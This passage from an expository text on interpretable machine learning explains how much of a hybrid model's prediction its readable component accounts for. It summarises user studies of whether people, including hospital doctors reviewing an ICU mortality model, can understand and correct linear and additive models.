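Without orthogonalization, the ratio can exceed 100%. For example, if s is 3 × age and r is −2 × age, the ratio is 900%. Even after orthogonalization, the parts can be correlated on new data, so the ratio is worth computing on test rows as well.

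The share also describes variation in the model's predictions, not in the outcome. If a well-calibrated model has an R² of 0.30 and a share of 90%, its structured component accounts for only about 27% of the variation in actual prices. Because the share is an average over cases, the remainder can reverse the direction of an effect for some people even when the share is high, as the sign error rates in the credit models showed.

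### What people understood in experiments

The best-known experiments on whether people can use a readable component tested the simplest kind, a linear regression. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with the regression's help.

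Some participants saw a model with two features, and others saw one with eight. Half of each group saw the model's coefficients, and the other half saw only its prediction. The two models made identical predictions for nearly all the apartments, so any difference in behavior came from the presentation. For each apartment, participants in the first experiment guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price.

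People who saw the two-feature model with its coefficients were best at guessing its predictions. They did not follow those predictions more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box, although following the model would usually have made them more accurate. People who saw the eight-feature model with its coefficients were worst at guessing its predictions.

The experiment used the last two apartments to test whether people notice when the model makes a mistake. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so its prediction for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms was far too high. People who saw the coefficients corrected this prediction less than people who didn't. The result was the same in a second experiment with prices closer to the US average.

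Two further experiments suggest an explanation. When participants wrote down their own estimate before learning about the model, those who saw the coefficients corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When a note pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients essentially disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the extra information probably overloaded people and distracted them from the apartment itself. These results support warning users about unusual cases more strongly than they support hiding the coefficients, since the harm depended on how the task was set up.

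Longer calculations are also harder to follow. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to work out a model's output for a given input, and to say how the output would change if the input changed slightly. Participants' accuracy fell as the number of operations rose. For an additive model with 20 features, a reader must look up and add 20 heights. A full pairwise model requires 210 lookups, so by this measure it should be much harder to follow by hand.

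Hegselmann and colleagues tested a pairwise additive model with twelve doctors from the anesthesiology and intensive-care department of a German university hospital. The model predicted death in hospital from measurements over the first 48 hours of intensive care. After a ten-minute training video, each doctor examined four risk curves and four surfaces. Half of these plots agreed with medical knowledge and half contradicted it.

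| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Read a risk from a plot, or find a value with a given risk | 91% correct |
| Judge yes-or-no statements about a plot's important properties | 83% correct |
| Rate one's certainty of having understood | Typical answer "certain" |
| Decide whether the model should keep a curve or surface | Agreement of 0.01, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect |

The doctors scored 83%, but guessing alone would give 50%. If they guessed whenever they didn't know an answer, they knew about two thirds of the answers. Medical specialists scored 89% and residents 78%, but with four doctors in each group, this difference could be due to chance. Surprisingly, the doctors did about as well on surfaces as on curves, and equally well on plots that contradicted medical knowledge as on plots that didn't.

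The near-zero agreement is the more troubling result for anyone hoping experts will repair a model by removing its bad parts. Hegselmann and colleagues think the doctors had different standards. Some kept most plots and planned to treat the predictions with caution, while others kept only the plots that matched what they knew. The safety of the final model would then depend on which doctor reviewed it. A hospital could reduce the problem by agreeing beforehand on when to remove a plot.

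The doctors complained most often about surfaces with weak signals and no sharp borders, and about risks that fluctuated with small changes in a value. Several also mentioned bins too narrow to see and odd behavior at extreme values. These complaints support Koike's view that readability depends on the fitted shapes, not just the type of model.

Making the model small enough for the doctors to review in a reasonable time also reduced its accuracy. Its AUC fell from 0.872 with 714 features to 0.850 with 34 features and 34 surfaces. That was still better than logistic regression on the same 34 features, which had an AUC of 0.794. Almost all of the loss came from using fewer features, since choosing 34 of the 561 possible surfaces lowered the AUC by only about 0.002.

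In the bike-rental study described earlier, the 54% of correct answers for the locally additive model and the 34% for the pairwise model are averages over two questions, with 25 people answering each:

| Question about the hour | Locally additive curves | Curve and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| How long until the prediction falls by 50 rentals? | 40% | 12% |
| The other question | 68% | 56% |

Most of the advantage came from the first question, on which participants did poorly with both groups of plots. Expertise did not help people with the heat maps. The 13 participants who called themselves advanced or expert answered 31% correctly with the heat maps and 65% with the locally additive curves. But the five warm-up questions covered only the locally additive plots, which probably raised scores on those plots. The low heat map scores also conflict somewhat with the doctors' results, perhaps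 because the doctors answered questions about one surface at a time, while these participants had to combine several.

The doctors and the bike-rental participants worked with additive models that contained curves, while the apartment experiments used only slopes. None of these experiments included a hybrid model, so it is unknown whether people who see a coefficient next to an opaque remainder would remember that the coefficient describes only part of the prediction. A direct test could show people Model A and Model B from above, with and without their shares of 90% and 20%, and ask which of two houses each model would price higher.
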